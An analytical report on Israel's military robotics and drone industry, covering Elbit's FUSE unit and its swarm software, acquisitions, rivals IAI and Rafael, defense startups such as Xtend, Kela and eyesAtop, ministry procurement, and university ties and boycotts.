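FUSE is the Elbit unit that develops autonomous combat systems. It belongs to the company's command systems and cyber division and combines at least four related units, according to The Jerusalem Post. On 9 September, the day after Zamir's speech in Haifa, Elbit unveiled the product range and showed the newspaper and a few other outlets around a FUSE plant. FUSE had been operating under that name since at least May, though some reports treated it as new.

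Elbit's FUSE unit has 160 employees, 110 of them at the plant the reporters visited, while Elbit as a whole has more than 21,000. FUSE probably depends on its parent company for much of its manufacturing and for supporting customers abroad.

Elbit Systems' *One2Many* (2026) lists seven groups of products. One is Pirani-X, a swarm of small drones that search for and strike targets. For fighting in cities, FUSE offers ground robots and drones that destroy themselves in an attack. Other machines travel beside tanks or launch from them. For borders, Elbit combines fixed and mobile machines that patrol large areas with little human involvement. It also sells kits that let existing vehicles drive themselves off-road.

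The Jerusalem Post reported that FUSE's drones cost from $2,000 to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even the lowest price is roughly twice Xtend's in the 2025 tender. The two products may differ considerably, but Elbit does not seem to be trying to sell the cheapest drones.

FUSE acquired some of its ground technology by buying Blue White Robotics, known as Bluewhite. On 27 May 2026 it announced that it had bought all of the company's shares, according to Globes' *Elbit Systems unit buys Israeli AI company* (2026). The companies did not disclose the price. CTech reported that Bluewhite started in Tel Aviv in 2017 and raised venture capital from Insight Partners, Entrée Capital and others. Its Pathfinder kit makes ordinary vehicles self-driving, and its Compass software manages fleets of them.

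Pathfinder works on vehicles from different manufacturers, according to Ynetnews' *Elbit's FUSE buys Bluewhite to expand ground robotics and autonomy portfolio*. This should appeal to an army that owns many kinds of vehicle and cannot afford to replace them all with robots. Compass may need more adaptation because it runs in the cloud, and soldiers near the front cannot count on a data connection.

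Elbit says that the systems in its FUSE range have flown more than 1,000,000 operational hours and worked autonomously on the ground for more than 100,000, and that customers have received thousands of drones and hundreds of ground vehicles. The flight figure is plausible, since 5,000 drones, for example, would reach it at 200 hours each. Elbit did not say how many of those hours the drones flew autonomously.

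The ground figure may include many hours driven on farms. When FUSE bought Bluewhite, the company was already claiming more than 100,000 autonomous hours on farm machines and defense vehicles. Elbit gave the same round number for FUSE's ground hours less than four months later. Most of those hours may therefore be Bluewhite's, and the share driven on farms is unknown. Driving between rows of trees is useful practice for off-road navigation, but it doesn't test how a vehicle performs under fire or when its signals are jammed.

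### How one operator directs many machines

Elbit's Dominion-X software is supposed to let an army fly hundreds of FPV drones at once without a pilot for each one. Elbit calls this approach "One2Many."

The operator sets a task, such as checking a row of buildings for people. Dominion-X divides the task among the available machines and coordinates them as they move, according to NEWSru.co.il. Elbit has not published how Dominion-X does this, but any such program needs data on each machine's approximate location, payload and remaining power. To check the buildings, it might send drones with thermal cameras over the roofs and a ground robot to the door.

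The machines share what they detect over a common network. If one drone detects a vehicle leaving, the software could send another to follow it without waiting for the operator to relay this. Elbit says this works even where an enemy has jammed satellite navigation. The machines then need another way to find their positions, and FUSE's ground kits include a visual positioning system for vehicles.

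Dominion-X can also recognize probable targets and home in on them, but Elbit officials told The Jerusalem Post that a person must approve each targeting decision. The operator presumably also deals with problems the software cannot handle, such as a robot stuck in rubble.

The need for human approval limits how many machines one person can direct. As a hypothetical example, if 60 drones each reported a possible target every ten minutes, six reports would arrive every minute. If a person needed two minutes to judge each one, the unit would need twelve people just to make decisions, however well the software flew the drones. Elbit's officials described the same limit. They said that swarms could reduce the number of soldiers needed for defense, while an attack might require more people, depending on the mission. A strike near many civilians would need more soldiers to analyze the situation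 than one in an empty area.

One operator could therefore plausibly supervise a large group during patrols and searches. The savings in manpower are likely to be much smaller for attacks in a crowded city, where the IDF has done much of its recent fighting, unless the army spends less time on each decision.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The best outside evidence for any FUSE product comes from the US Army and covers only one drone, Thor, a multirotor aircraft that fits in a backpack. In May 2026 the Army added Thor to the drones it gives to infantry companies. It chose Thor and two competing models after a flight demonstration and after checking whether their makers could produce them in quantity, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army expands company-level SUAS solutions by adding three new systems* (2026).

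The American company Mistral holds the contract, worth about $20 million. The Army received only one bid, according to the contract database HigherGov, so Thor did not beat a rival on price. The selection is still good evidence that Thor flies well and can be built, but it doesn't show whether Dominion-X works, since a drone can pass a flight test without software that coordinates it with other drones.

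At the plant, the Jerusalem Post's reporter saw a working FUSE production line, with technicians fitting cameras and wings, rooms for simulating strong wind, and dozens of finished machines, some packed for delivery. The article does not describe a swarm in operation. It claims that Elbit's products outperform those of many competitors and are better at connecting air and ground swarms, but it cites no test. CTech's *Elbit unveils FUSE to coordinate swarms of autonomous systems on the battlefield* was more careful and attributed the claims about flight hours, deliveries and deployments in Israel, the United States and Europe to Elbit.

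A US Army test suggests that Elbit's claim is believable in principle. In July 2026 the Army tested a Black Hawk helicopter as the carrier for a group of autonomous Altius-700 drones, according to the Russian technology site SecurityLab's *Дроны должны думать сами* (2026). The crew set an overall task and the drones divided the reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves, while a person kept control of target selection and the last stage of the attack. No outside body seems to have reported how many machines a single Dominion-X operator has controlled, or how the system performed under jamming.

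Elbit already had swarm software before September. Rozouvan wrote that the ministry's December 2024 contracts with the company probably included small drones that run Legion-X, the software for an Elbit system that coordinates swarms of surveillance aircraft. If so, the IDF probably already has some experience with Elbit swarms. Dominion-X may be a new version of Legion-X or a separate product. Elbit's September announcement did not mention Legion-X.

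### What the ministry has ordered from Elbit

According to the Israel Ministry of Defense, Elbit agreed under the December 2024 contracts to supply reconnaissance drones that can work in "Seek & Strike" swarms, attack and surveillance drones for combat troops, and very small drones for strikes in cities. Elbit also agreed to provide communications that would keep unmanned systems connected under difficult conditions. Zamir signed the contracts as director general, a few weeks before he opened the Administration.

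Lappin notes in *Israel orders Elbit UAVs for ground forces* that the ministry did not name the models. But the descriptions fit later FUSE products fairly closely. Elbit now calls Pirani-X a "seek and strike" swarm, and its urban systems include small attack drones. Since DDR&D and the Ground Forces helped develop the 2024 systems, public research money probably contributed to what Elbit now sells abroad.

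Also in December 2024, Elbit unveiled TerminaThor, a weapon that can drop up to six 1.2-kilogram bomblets one at a time. Rozouvan reported that an operator has to be in the loop before it attacks.

The ministry has since publicized much larger orders from Elbit, but for munitions. *Israel MOD Signs $260M Contract with Elbit Systems* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025) covers one such order, *Israel MOD Expands Defense Industrial Base* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2026) covers later ones, and the ministry publicized another in April 2026.

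| Announced | What the ministry ordered | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Drones and autonomous systems | About $40 million |
| August 2025 | Aerial munitions | About $260 million |
| January 2026 | Air munitions | About $183 million |
| April 2026 | Aerial munitions | Over $200 million |

The three munitions orders are together worth about 16 times as much as the drone contracts. But the ministry has probably bought more drones than it has announced, since Zomer named both drones and munitions as main sources of Elbit's growth in the third quarter of 2026. Some of these drones may be large aircraft such as the Hermes, which the air force has flown for years, rather than FUSE's small drones.

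The total value of FUSE's orders is unclear. SecurityLab wrote that the unit had already won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, including Thor for the US Army and deals in Europe. Elbit gave no total in its September announcement. The Thor contract is worth about $20 million, and part of that goes to Mistral.

Elbit has large European orders that include unmanned aircraft. One country ordered over $1.6 billion of equipment, including FPV drones and loitering weapons, which circle over an area before attacking, according to Fiorenza's *European country orders defence equipment from Elbit Systems*. Another order, worth about $1.4 billion over five years, includes "uncrewed autonomous solutions", according to Drones Magazin's *Elbit Systems Awarded Approximately $1.4 Billion Contract for Extensive Military Modernization Programs*. Both orders also include artillery or other conventional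 weapons, and neither announcement gives FUSE's share. A total in the hundreds of millions for FUSE is therefore possible, but there is no good evidence for it.

### Elbit's move under the sea

Elbit has also been expanding at sea. Zamir promised the Navy more autonomous capabilities, and Elbit already makes the Seagull, a 12-meter unmanned boat that can patrol for up to four days and hunt for mines or submarines. Eyal Dahan, FUSE's chief executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the unit was also working on swarms at sea.

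In October 2026 Elbit bought International Submarine Engineering (ISE), a Canadian company with more than 50 years of experience, according to CTech's *Elbit expands into underwater autonomy with acquisition of Canadian robotics company* (2026). ISE makes autonomous underwater vehicles, whose uses include surveillance, mine clearance and anti-submarine work. It also makes remotely operated underwater vehicles, according to Naval News' *Elbit Systems Expands Underwater and Maritime Autonomy Capabilities with Acquisition of ISE* (2026).

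Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so an operator cannot easily steer a distant underwater vehicle without a cable, and on a long mission the vehicle has to navigate for itself. Elbit has thus bought experience with a harder kind of autonomy than most small drones need. It soon made plans to show underwater drones at the Euronaval exhibition in Paris, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit Systems to present underwater drones at Euronaval 2026 in Paris*, so it evidently hopes to sell to foreign navies as well as Israel's.

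### Israel Aerospace Industries

IAI, Israel's largest defense contractor, specializes in bigger and more expensive machines than most of FUSE's. Its best-known unmanned aircraft are the Heron and the larger Heron TP, which the Israeli Air Force uses for long missions. IAI's drones have struck targets far from Israel's borders over the last three years of war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reinventing the battlefield*. Crews on the ground supervise these aircraft, which can take off and land automatically.

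IAI also made one of the earliest weapons able to choose a target without an operator. The Harpy, which dates from around the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. The later Harop allows more human control than the Harpy, since an operator watches through a camera and can call off the attack.

IAI has adapted the army's heavy D9 bulldozers to run without a driver, and the IDF has used unmanned D9s in Gaza. A bulldozer that clears mined roads is a good candidate for automation because it moves slowly and its driver is in great danger. In 2023, IAI's subsidiary Elta unveiled the BlueWhale, an unmanned submarine about 11 meters long for gathering intelligence and detecting submarines and mines. It could compete with the Canadian technology that Elbit has bought.

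Demand for IAI's products is strong. Its operating profit rose by about 54 percent to $751 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Maariv's *גידול עצום* (2026). Much of this probably has little to do with robots, since IAI also makes satellites and the Arrow missile defense system.

Boaz Levy, IAI's chairman, told The Jerusalem Post that the company tries to look "two generations ahead" and searches for answers decades in advance. This approach makes sense for missile interceptors but suits small drones less well, because an enemy can change its radio frequencies or switch to fiber-optic cables within months.

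### Rafael

Rafael is best known for missile defense systems such as Iron Dome. Its unmanned products are mostly smaller than IAI's. Its Protector, an armed patrol boat that sailors steer remotely, entered Israeli service in the 2000s. Rafael also makes the Spike Firefly, a small rotor-driven loitering weapon that infantry can send around a corner or over a wall. The operator can bring it back if there is nothing to attack.

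The IDF appears to have used the Firefly in Gaza. Dow Jones reported that in July 2025 Rafael advertised it with footage of one hovering, then exploding and killing a person there. Rafael removed the clip after an angry reaction online. The advertisement is better evidence of combat use than most company claims, but a single edited video doesn't show how often the weapon works.

Most of Rafael's experience with automated decisions probably comes from defensive systems. Its Trophy system, mounted on armored vehicles, detects an incoming missile and fires at it automatically, because the crew would not have time to react. Similar detection and tracking skills should help against small attack drones. The technology chiefs of Rafael, IAI and Elbit named FPV drones as the main threat when they discussed future wars at a conference, according to Ynetnews. All three companies can therefore expect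 to sell both drones and defenses against them.

### Buying startups and working with them

Before the war, Israel's technology and defense sectors worked together less than outsiders might expect. Levaton, in *Brought together by war, defense-tech partnerships put startups on front lines*, called their wartime partnership a "shotgun wedding". The large contractors now openly seek out startups. The work of Elbit Systems' vice president of innovation, Eli Friedman, includes finding civilian technology with military uses, according to the company's *Where Startups Meet Strategy*.

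In a partnership, the startup typically supplies one component, such as software that recognizes objects in video, and the contractor builds it into a larger weapon. The Jerusalem Post reported that IAI was working more with smaller firms on autonomous systems and AI for managing missions. Rafael has also worked more with younger companies on targeting, sensing and autonomy. The newspaper named no partners or contracts, so it is unclear how much of either company's work involves such partnerships.

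Acquisitions are easier to trace. Besides Elbit's acquisitions in 2026, Rafael and a partner bought the drone maker Aeronautics in 2019, and IAI bought half of another, BlueBird, in 2020. Rafael now wants to buy companies on a larger scale. In June 2026, it and the Israeli investment company Elron announced a $300 million fund to buy controlling stakes in companies whose technology has both civilian and military uses, according to CTech. The fund is close in size to the roughly NIS 1 billion in orders that startups received in the first half of 2026.

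A startup's founders may well welcome an offer. Bluewhite's chief executive, Ben Alfi, said that joining FUSE would bring its technology to scale. A sale also repays investors, who then have more reason to back the next defense startup. The result is less clear for the IDF, because Bluewhite was an independent supplier whose kit worked on anyone's vehicle. Now that Elbit owns it, a rival vehicle maker may hesitate to depend on a competitor for its steering software.

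### Are the large contractors too slow?

The main argument for the large contractors is that they can turn a working prototype into a mass-produced system. The Jerusalem Post argued in September that they remain indispensable for their factories, supply chains and ability to combine many parts into one system. Elbit's domestic plants, with thousands of workers, were already running at surge capacity for the ministry in 2025, and startups with one good drone rarely have production on that scale.

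Integration may be the stronger argument for large contractors. A drone that works alongside a tank has to share the crew's maps and radios and not be mistaken for an enemy. Elbit already supplies both command systems and drones, so it can design them together. Large companies can also support products for longer. Elbit's US subsidiary Avandra will help provide training and technical support for the American Thor contract, The Jerusalem Post reported.

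Manufacturing capacity matters less for simple drones. Ukraine said in July 2026 that it could make 10 million small drones a year, whereas Elbit says FUSE has delivered thousands. Smaller Israeli firms can also make weapons in some quantity. The Tel Aviv company SpearUAV said in September that it had nearly 1,000 loitering weapons ready for customers.

Dahan answered critics who say large contractors move slowly by pointing to one FUSE drone that engineers had updated four times in three years, or about once every nine months. That is quick for a traditional weapon, but The Jerusalem Post wrote that modern armies need software updates within weeks, the pace startups are used to. The comparison is a little unfair because Dahan may have meant changes to the whole aircraft, and Elbit could be updating the software more often.

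Large contractors may also crowd out newcomers, because they know the ministry's officials and can more easily qualify for exemptions from public tenders. But the drone tenders of the last two years provide little evidence that this is happening at the cheap end of the market. Elbit lost to Xtend in 2025, and Elbit and Rafael lost to Ondas a year later. *Israeli reservists power surge in battlefield-tech startups amid Gaza war*, a Reuters report published by Ynetnews, suggests that competition from startups may push the large companies to change.

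The risk seems greater in software that controls many machines. If the IDF adopted Dominion-X widely, every other drone maker might have to connect its products to Elbit's network or lose sales. Elbit says its technology can work with an army's existing vehicles and unmanned systems, but its September announcement gave no terms for competitors to join. The ministry could avoid the problem by requiring a common technical standard, so that the army could replace the drones or the software without replacing both.

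## What do startups and universities contribute?

Israeli startups supply the IDF with small drones, ground robots and software that lets one soldier control machines from several manufacturers. They have beaten large contractors in at least two drone tenders, although they still receive a small part of the Defense Ministry's money. Universities educate many of the engineers, and Tel Aviv University holds a yearly defense technology conference with DDR&D, but it is unclear how much campus research ends up in the IDF's robots.

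### Do startups beat the large contractors?

Gold, the head of DDR&D, told the Tel Aviv conference on 1 December 2025 that startups were "competing directly with major defense contractors and winning." He cited a recent DDR&D competition in which several startups beat all the major defense companies for a contract to supply the IDF with advanced attack drones (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Iron Beam Laser System Development Complete*, 2025). He did not name the startups or give the contract's value.

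In Globes' *Israeli defense-tech startups attract $1b in investment* (2025), Gold said the startups had formed a consortium to compete with IAI, Elbit and Rafael. This does not match the Xtend order of August 2025, because Xtend won alone, the procurement directorate ran the tender, and the drones were far from advanced. Gold was probably describing a less public competition. His description sounds more like Digital Bat, in which Kela and eyesAtop worked together, but the ministry announced those winners seven months after he spoke.

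| Competition | Winners | Large contractors that lost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drones, August 2025 | Xtend | Elbit | About NIS 20 million |
| Gold's example, 2025 | An unnamed consortium | IAI, Elbit and Rafael | Unknown |
| Digital Bat, July–August 2026 | Kela and eyesAtop, then Airobotics | Elbit and Rafael | Perhaps several hundred million shekels |

So Gold was right, at least about small attack drones. The Xtend case is the weakest evidence of the three, because Elbit may not have tried very hard to win the tender. Drone makers had complained to Globes that the low price made it unprofitable for some of them. Digital Bat is better evidence, since a program of that size should interest any company. But Airobotics belongs to Ondas, which is not a startup itself. Ondas has bought several startups, and The Jerusalem Post valued it at $5.3 billion.

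Startups get a much smaller share of the defense ministry's budget than the large companies do. Globes reported that Gold decided to give startups, rather than the three large companies, at least 10 percent of the ministry's 2026 research and development budget. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Defense-Tech Companies Working With the DDR&D Raised Over $1 Billion* (2025) quotes Col. Yishai Kohn, who heads planning and economics at DDR&D, as promising a "double-digit percentage," but his figure also includes small and medium-sized companies. Startups also trail in purchasing. The ministry's munitions order from Elbit in August 2025 was worth about NIS 900 million, nearly as much as the NIS 1.08 billion in orders that all the startups received that year.

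Brig. Gen. Benny Aminov, who heads research and development at DDR&D, gave the newest figures at the 2026 conference. He said DDR&D had placed more than NIS 1 billion in orders with startups and defense-technology companies in 2026, according to Israel National News' *Israeli defense startups top $5B in IPOs and acquisitions* (2026). This is surprisingly low, because the ministry had already reported about NIS 1 billion for the first half of the year. Aminov may have given a round minimum or left out orders from other parts of the ministry.

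Orders may also have slowed after an unusual spring. In July, NEWSru.co.il reported that the ministry had spent NIS 1 billion in two months on defenses against drones. The suppliers included the young companies Kela, SmartShooter and Esh-Tech, as well as IAI's subsidiary Elta. If startups received a large part of that money, emergency spending explains much of their growth in the first half of 2026.

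More than 130 startups had joined the war effort by December 2025, according to Globes. About half worked on autonomy and AI, including drones, and about a quarter on sensors. The rest made products for navigation, electronic warfare and quantum technology. Kohn told the newspaper that the security forces could not take on 200 drone companies, and that persuading the forces to use new systems was one of DDR&D's harder tasks. Many of these companies will probably need a foreign customer or a buyer to survive.

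### Kela and eyesAtop

Kela, which started after the attack of 7 October 2023, makes software that connects civilian technology to military systems. It gathers data from many military and commercial sources, processes it in real time and displays it on one command screen, according to NEWSru.co.il. The design is open and modular, so in principle a unit could add another company's radar or drone without replacing the rest of the system. Globes wrote that Kela would become a real rival to Elbit in command and control if it succeeded. That would make the IDF less dependent on Elbit's Dominion-X, though Kela could gain the same kind of power over smaller drone makers.

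eyesAtop supplies what NEWSru.co.il called the operational "brain" of Digital Bat. One operator can direct several drones at once, follow them in real time and quickly pass a target from the drone that finds it to a weapon. Ynet's *Israeli startup eyesAtop builds unified drone platform for modern warfare* explains that most drones still have their own controllers and screens, and often need one operator each. eyesAtop's software works with drones from different makers. Infantry brigades already use it widely, and it has more than half a million hours of combat flight behind it, according to NEWSru.co.il, which did not give a source for the figure.

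Reports differ on who makes the drones for Digital Bat. NEWSru.co.il wrote that Xtend had already won the tender for the drones, while Calcalist described Kela and eyesAtop as the suppliers, responsible for assembly, integration and operation. The NEWSru.co.il report may refer to the 2025 order for hand-flown drones. CTech wrote that Kela and eyesAtop were to build the control platform, so they may well buy the aircraft from another company. The two companies had expected to be the only suppliers, and security sources acknowledged to Calcalist that adding Airobotics could reduce their share.

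Kela also has exclusive rights to sell the IDF an autonomous fixed-wing drone from the American company Starling, according to Globes' *Israeli defense-tech co Kela teams with Starling on drones*. This fits awkwardly with the ministry's wish to rely less on foreign suppliers, unless Kela eventually makes the aircraft in Israel. In May 2026, Kela was one of five winners of a Pentagon challenge to develop cheap lethal payloads for small drones, The Jerusalem Post reported. The prize was only $10,000, but the Pentagon recommended the winners' products to companies competing in its large drone program.

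Kela raised about $100 million in 2025 from investors including Sequoia, Lux Capital and IQT, the CIA's investment arm. By May 2026 it was raising another $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Calcalist's *Defense Technology*. The terms of its largest known IDF contract are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that valuation is based on sales. Baram, the ministry's director general, visited the company in November 2026. The visit suggests official interest but not special status, since he visited another supplier, Ari Arms, later that month.

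### Xtend looks abroad

Xtend is the best-known of the startups that have beaten Elbit, and it is now more American than Israeli. It began in Tel Aviv about seven years ago with gaming software that let anyone fly an FPV drone. In 2019 and 2020, soldiers used its headset system to bring down airborne threats over Gaza. Its chief executive, Aviv Shapira, told the news site DroneXL (2026) that they brought down about 3,500.

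The company's main product is an operating system called XOS. An operator taps a window or doorway on a screen and the drone flies there. Cameras and laser sensors help it hold its position indoors and in tunnels, where satellite navigation does not work. The 5,000 drones the IDF ordered in 2025 are considerably less autonomous.

The IDF has also used Xtend's more advanced drones. In Gaza, they could scan tunnels and drop grenades, according to Globes' *Israeli startups provide IDF with tech advantage*. Ynet's *Israeli firm XTEND, whose drones reportedly killed Sinwar* describes an attack system that Xtend developed with DDR&D and that the IDF already uses. The article cites foreign reports that an Xtend drone found the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar and hovered over his position, though its headline says the company's drones reportedly killed him.

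The IDF's 2025 order was worth about $6 million to Xtend, which is not enough to support the company. Xtend had revenue of $19.7 million in 2025 and lost $26.8 million, according to Globes' *We aim to be the global standard*. In the first quarter of 2026, its revenue more than tripled to $5.8 million, but it lost twice that amount. CTech reported two larger recent contracts with foreign buyers, a $15 million agreement with the defense ministry of a NATO country and a $12 million agreement with the US Department of Defense.

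Xtend raised $40 million in 2024. In September 2026 it merged with JFB, a Florida construction company, to get onto the New York Stock Exchange quickly. Its headquarters are now in Tampa, and one of its leaders told Globes, "The company is American." Xtend's *Combined company to begin trading on the NYSE* (2026) lists factories in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Israel and Latvia.

The Pentagon invited Xtend and 24 other companies to the first round of its drone program, but Xtend was not among the 11 that received orders. It qualified for the second round, whose results the Pentagon had not published by early September.

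The number of systems Xtend has in the field is also uncertain. Shapira told DroneXL it was about 25,000, but the company's written announcement that day put it at more than 12,500. Xtend had recently bought Atlas, a Latvian robot maker with 4,200 systems, which would account for only a third of the difference. The written figure is safer. If Xtend has delivered the whole IDF order and included it in the count, about 40 percent of those 12,500 systems are simple drones that a soldier flies by hand.

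Aminov also said that startups working with DDR&D had gone public or found buyers in 2026 in deals worth more than $5 billion. Most of that is probably not money the companies can spend. Xtend's merger, for example, brought in only about $68 million in cash, although DroneXL put the company's value at the listing at $1.5 billion. If Aminov counted companies at their full value, his total reflects investors' expectations more than the money available for new factories.

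The IDF still matters to a company like Xtend because its orders help the company win others. Kohn told Globes that when foreign investors asked whether a startup had orders from the ministry, DDR&D would confirm it. In the first half of 2025, a record 12 Israeli startups signed export contracts under agreements between governments. The IDF may have to wait behind larger foreign customers, though the ministry's insistence on an Israeli assembly line in 2025 should reduce that risk a little.

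### Ground robots and the companies that make them

Robotican makes the Rooster, a small robot that flies and rolls along the ground. Rolling uses less power than hovering, so the Rooster can watch a room for longer. The company also has a robot dog. The IDF appears to use the Rooster, since The Jerusalem Post's *Inside the IDF push to deploy smarter, faster robots across the frontlines* mentions "hybrid drone-rovers" in the army's growing fleet and pictures one, though it does not mention a contract or a quantity. Robotican lost the 2025 drone tender to Xtend and bid again in 2026. There seem to be no public figures for its funding or its sales to the IDF.

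Ondas now owns several Israeli firms, including Roboteam, an older maker of ground robots for soldiers and police, and Sentrycs, a counter-drone company it bought for $225 million. One of its early purchases was Airobotics, in a 2023 share deal that valued the company at about $15 million. By 2026 Airobotics was part of Digital Bat. Some buyers are Israeli, such as the drone maker UVision, which bought SpearUAV in 2025 for at least $80 million, according to Globes.

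These purchases give small companies money and a sales force, but they also put Israeli military technology under foreign control. An investor whom Ondas will not identify has put about $1 billion into the company. The ministry has held up Ondas's proposed takeover of mPrest, which makes the command system for Iron Dome. The Jerusalem Post wrote that the ministry had blocked the deal, while Calcalist wrote that the ministry was still reviewing it. The ministry seems willing to buy cheap drones from Ondas but more cautious about letting it own sensitive software.

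The army also builds robots itself. The Jerusalem Post visited a development center on an IDF base in central Israel that works with DDR&D and civilian companies. The center is separate from the Administration, and the newspaper did not connect it with the planned branch. When a unit asks for a robot, the center's engineers make parts, buy components or call in a company, then test whether soldiers can use the result safely under pressure. The center's commander, Maj. A., said that every robotic system set up during the war had started there.

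The best-known product is the "Iron Beast," a Vietnam-era M113 armored personnel carrier that soldiers steer remotely. The army had planned to sell thousands of M113s for scrap, but it now has several hundred robotic ones. Each conversion takes several weeks. A startup is more likely to supply a camera or a steering kit for this kind of machine than the whole vehicle.

Maj. A. also said that some companies, which he did not name, had failed to adapt civilian products that worked well until they reached the battlefield. Such failures rarely make the news, and most published accounts come from the ministry or the companies, so the startups probably look more successful than they are.

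Startups are less prominent at sea. Xtend's operating system also runs on boats, but large contractors make the best-known Israeli unmanned vessels, such as Elbit's Seagull and IAI's BlueWhale. A vessel that has to stay at sea for days is much harder for a small company to build and test than a drone.

### How many of the machines steer themselves?

Sarig's figure of "tens of thousands of autonomous systems" in what he called the first robotics war is believable if he counted every kind of unmanned machine, but soldiers probably controlled many of them directly.

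Sarig's talk was mostly about ground robots, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli official says Gaza conflict was 'first robotics war'*. He showed a six-wheeled robot, a column of armored bulldozers, and several unmanned M113s opening a route together, and described smaller robots delivering supplies. In its own summary, the website used weaker wording than Sarig, referring to "thousands of unmanned systems" without the word "autonomous."

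Armored vehicles can only be a tiny part of Sarig's total, since the army had a few hundred robotic M113s half a year later. Most of the rest must have been small drones. Few of these can have come from Xtend's order for 5,000, because the ministry had placed it only that August. Globes reported that the IDF had also ordered drones from the Chinese makers DJI and Autel. Ordinary camera drones like these can hover and fly home on their own, so they meet a loose definition of autonomy, even though a soldier usually decides where they go.

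Sarig also mentioned tens of thousands of hours of data from drone flights and thousands of hours from ground robots. These figures probably refer to recordings that DDR&D had collected, which developers can use to train AI, not the machines' total operating time. Divided among tens of thousands of machines, the hours average roughly one each. An attack drone may fly only once, for a few minutes, but many reconnaissance drones fly almost daily, and eyesAtop's software alone has supposedly logged half a million hours.

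Nobody seems to have published a count of the systems that can steer themselves. Most of the evidence suggests that large ground vehicles are remotely controlled. The Jerusalem Post called the D9 Panda bulldozer "fully robotic and autonomous," but also reported that its operators could now control it from tens of kilometers away, compared with three to five before. In November 2026, the Hebrew site of Israel National News profiled a robotics unit whose soldiers work kilometers behind the front, operating machines that demolish buildings, kill militants and search enemy territory.

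Small drones have more autonomy. One that flies to a doorway after an operator taps on the doorway can at least navigate on its own. Thousands of the IDF's drones could plausibly do something similar, at least for part of a flight. Sarig did not say that any of the machines chose their own targets, so his figure is not evidence of how many do.

The description "first robotics war" is also debatable, since Ukraine had pledged to make about 4.5 million drones in 2025 alone. Sarig may have meant that no army had used so many kinds of ground robot before, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

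### The Tel Aviv conference

DDR&D and Tel Aviv University have held a defense technology conference every December since 2024. The Blavatnik Cyber Research Center and the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security host it for the university. The chairman in 2025 was Isaac Ben-Israel, a professor and retired major general who directs the Blavatnik center and ran DDR&D around 2000.

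Tel Aviv University's DefenseTech Week is more a trade and policy event than an academic one. In 2025, 29 percent of attendees came from technology companies, 26 percent from the military, 20 percent from government, 15 percent from academia and 10 percent from investors, according to the university's *DefenseTech Week*. JNS listed Palantir and Lockheed Martin among the participants. Startups were eager to advertise their products as "battle-tested," according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel's War-Tested Tech Draws Buyers* (2025).

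Officials also use the conference to explain their plans. In December 2026, Baram said the ministry wanted more defense companies, was opening the market to competition and was shortening procurement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Baram predicts robots will lead all wars, Israel eyes space, autonomous weapons*. He also predicted that robots might lead all wars within ten years. Startup founders and researchers who attend could learn a good deal about what the ministry intends to buy.

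### Engineers and campus research

The universities' most important contribution is probably the people they train. Since 1979, DDR&D and the air force have run Talpiot, a program in which selected recruits study subjects such as physics and computer science at the Hebrew University and then work on military research. Many other engineers take a degree before or after their service. They often move between the army, startups and large contractors and take their knowledge of operations with them, as The Jerusalem Post described in September.

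eyesAtop is a good example. Its leaders, Udi Oster and Daniel Almog, are veterans of Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, and Oster saw the shortage of drones at the front. Senior officials move as well. In August 2026 Calcalist reported that Yehuda Almakias, a former head of research and development at DDR&D, was joining Ondas as a vice president. People like these know what the army needs and why earlier products failed. Their moves also make it harder for outsiders to be sure that the ministry treats every bidder alike.

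DDR&D has funded academic research for many years, but it is hard to tell from officials' public statements how much of that money goes to robotics and AI, or whether the Administration shares any laboratories with universities. Sarig mentioned the Administration's work with "research institutions" without naming a university, laboratory or project. Secrecy may partly explain the lack of detail.

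At the 2026 conference, Aminov called on startups and established defense companies to help develop the next generation of technology. Israel National News did not report a similar appeal to universities, although a university hosted him. This is weak evidence that DDR&D looks mainly to companies for its robots. Universities may have a larger role in other fields on Aminov's list, such as quantum technology and microelectronics, where a product can be many years away and few investors will wait that long. He said DDR&D was working to double its research budget, which could also mean more money for universities.

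### Criticism and boycotts

Some Israeli academics criticize the way the army uses AI. Eran Toch, an engineering professor at Tel Aviv University, told The Washington Post that AI had let the IDF produce lists of targets in Gaza at unprecedented speed, but that the systems had failed to adequately calculate the risk to civilians (*Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war*, 2026). He was criticizing how the systems performed, not his university's work with the ministry.

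Several foreign universities have objected to Israeli universities' ties to the military. In 2024, Ghent University in Belgium decided to end its cooperation with Israeli universities and research institutes after a review raised concerns about their links with the government and the military. In 2025, the board of Trinity College Dublin voted to cut its institutional ties with Israel. The heads of Israel's universities oppose such boycotts, arguing that their institutions are independent of the government and employ many of its critics.

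That is a fair answer to the charge that the universities speak for the government, but it does not really address Ghent's concern about military links. A yearly conference held jointly with DDR&D is an easy example of those links. But boycotting a whole university mostly affects people who have nothing to do with weapons, and it probably does little to slow military robotics, since classified projects seldom depend on foreign campuses.

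Foreign restrictions may hurt startups more than larger companies. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed excluding Israeli companies from a European Union fund for startups, citing drones and AI as examples of technology with both civilian and military uses. The member states did not approve the proposal that summer. In June 2026, wooden boards blocked the Israeli stands at Eurosatory, a large arms exhibition near Paris, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense. Arms fairs are among the few places where a small company can meet many foreign armies at once, so being shut out would hurt a startup that depends on exports more than it would hurt Elbit.

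## How have companies and investors reacted?

Investment in Israeli defense startups roughly tripled in 2026, and the American company Shield AI plans to open an office in Israel. Neither development appears to be a response to the IDF's new branch. No named executive, founder or investor seems to have commented publicly on the branch, although several have complained about how the defense establishment buys from them.

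### Comments on the branch

The main English-language reports on the branch quote Zamir rather than the companies. Globes published a Hebrew item of about 70 words on 2 November, which left little room for reactions. An executive may well have discussed the branch in a less prominent Hebrew interview, but there is no sign of a public campaign for or against it.

Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about the branch. It has no known commander or budget, and Zamir has not said whether it will buy anything. Companies would gain little by praising it and might annoy an important customer by criticizing it.

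Elbit unveiled its FUSE range the day after Zamir's speech, but it almost certainly planned the launch and factory tour before then. At most, it may have chosen the date with the IDF's plans in mind, since Zamir had already discussed them in public.

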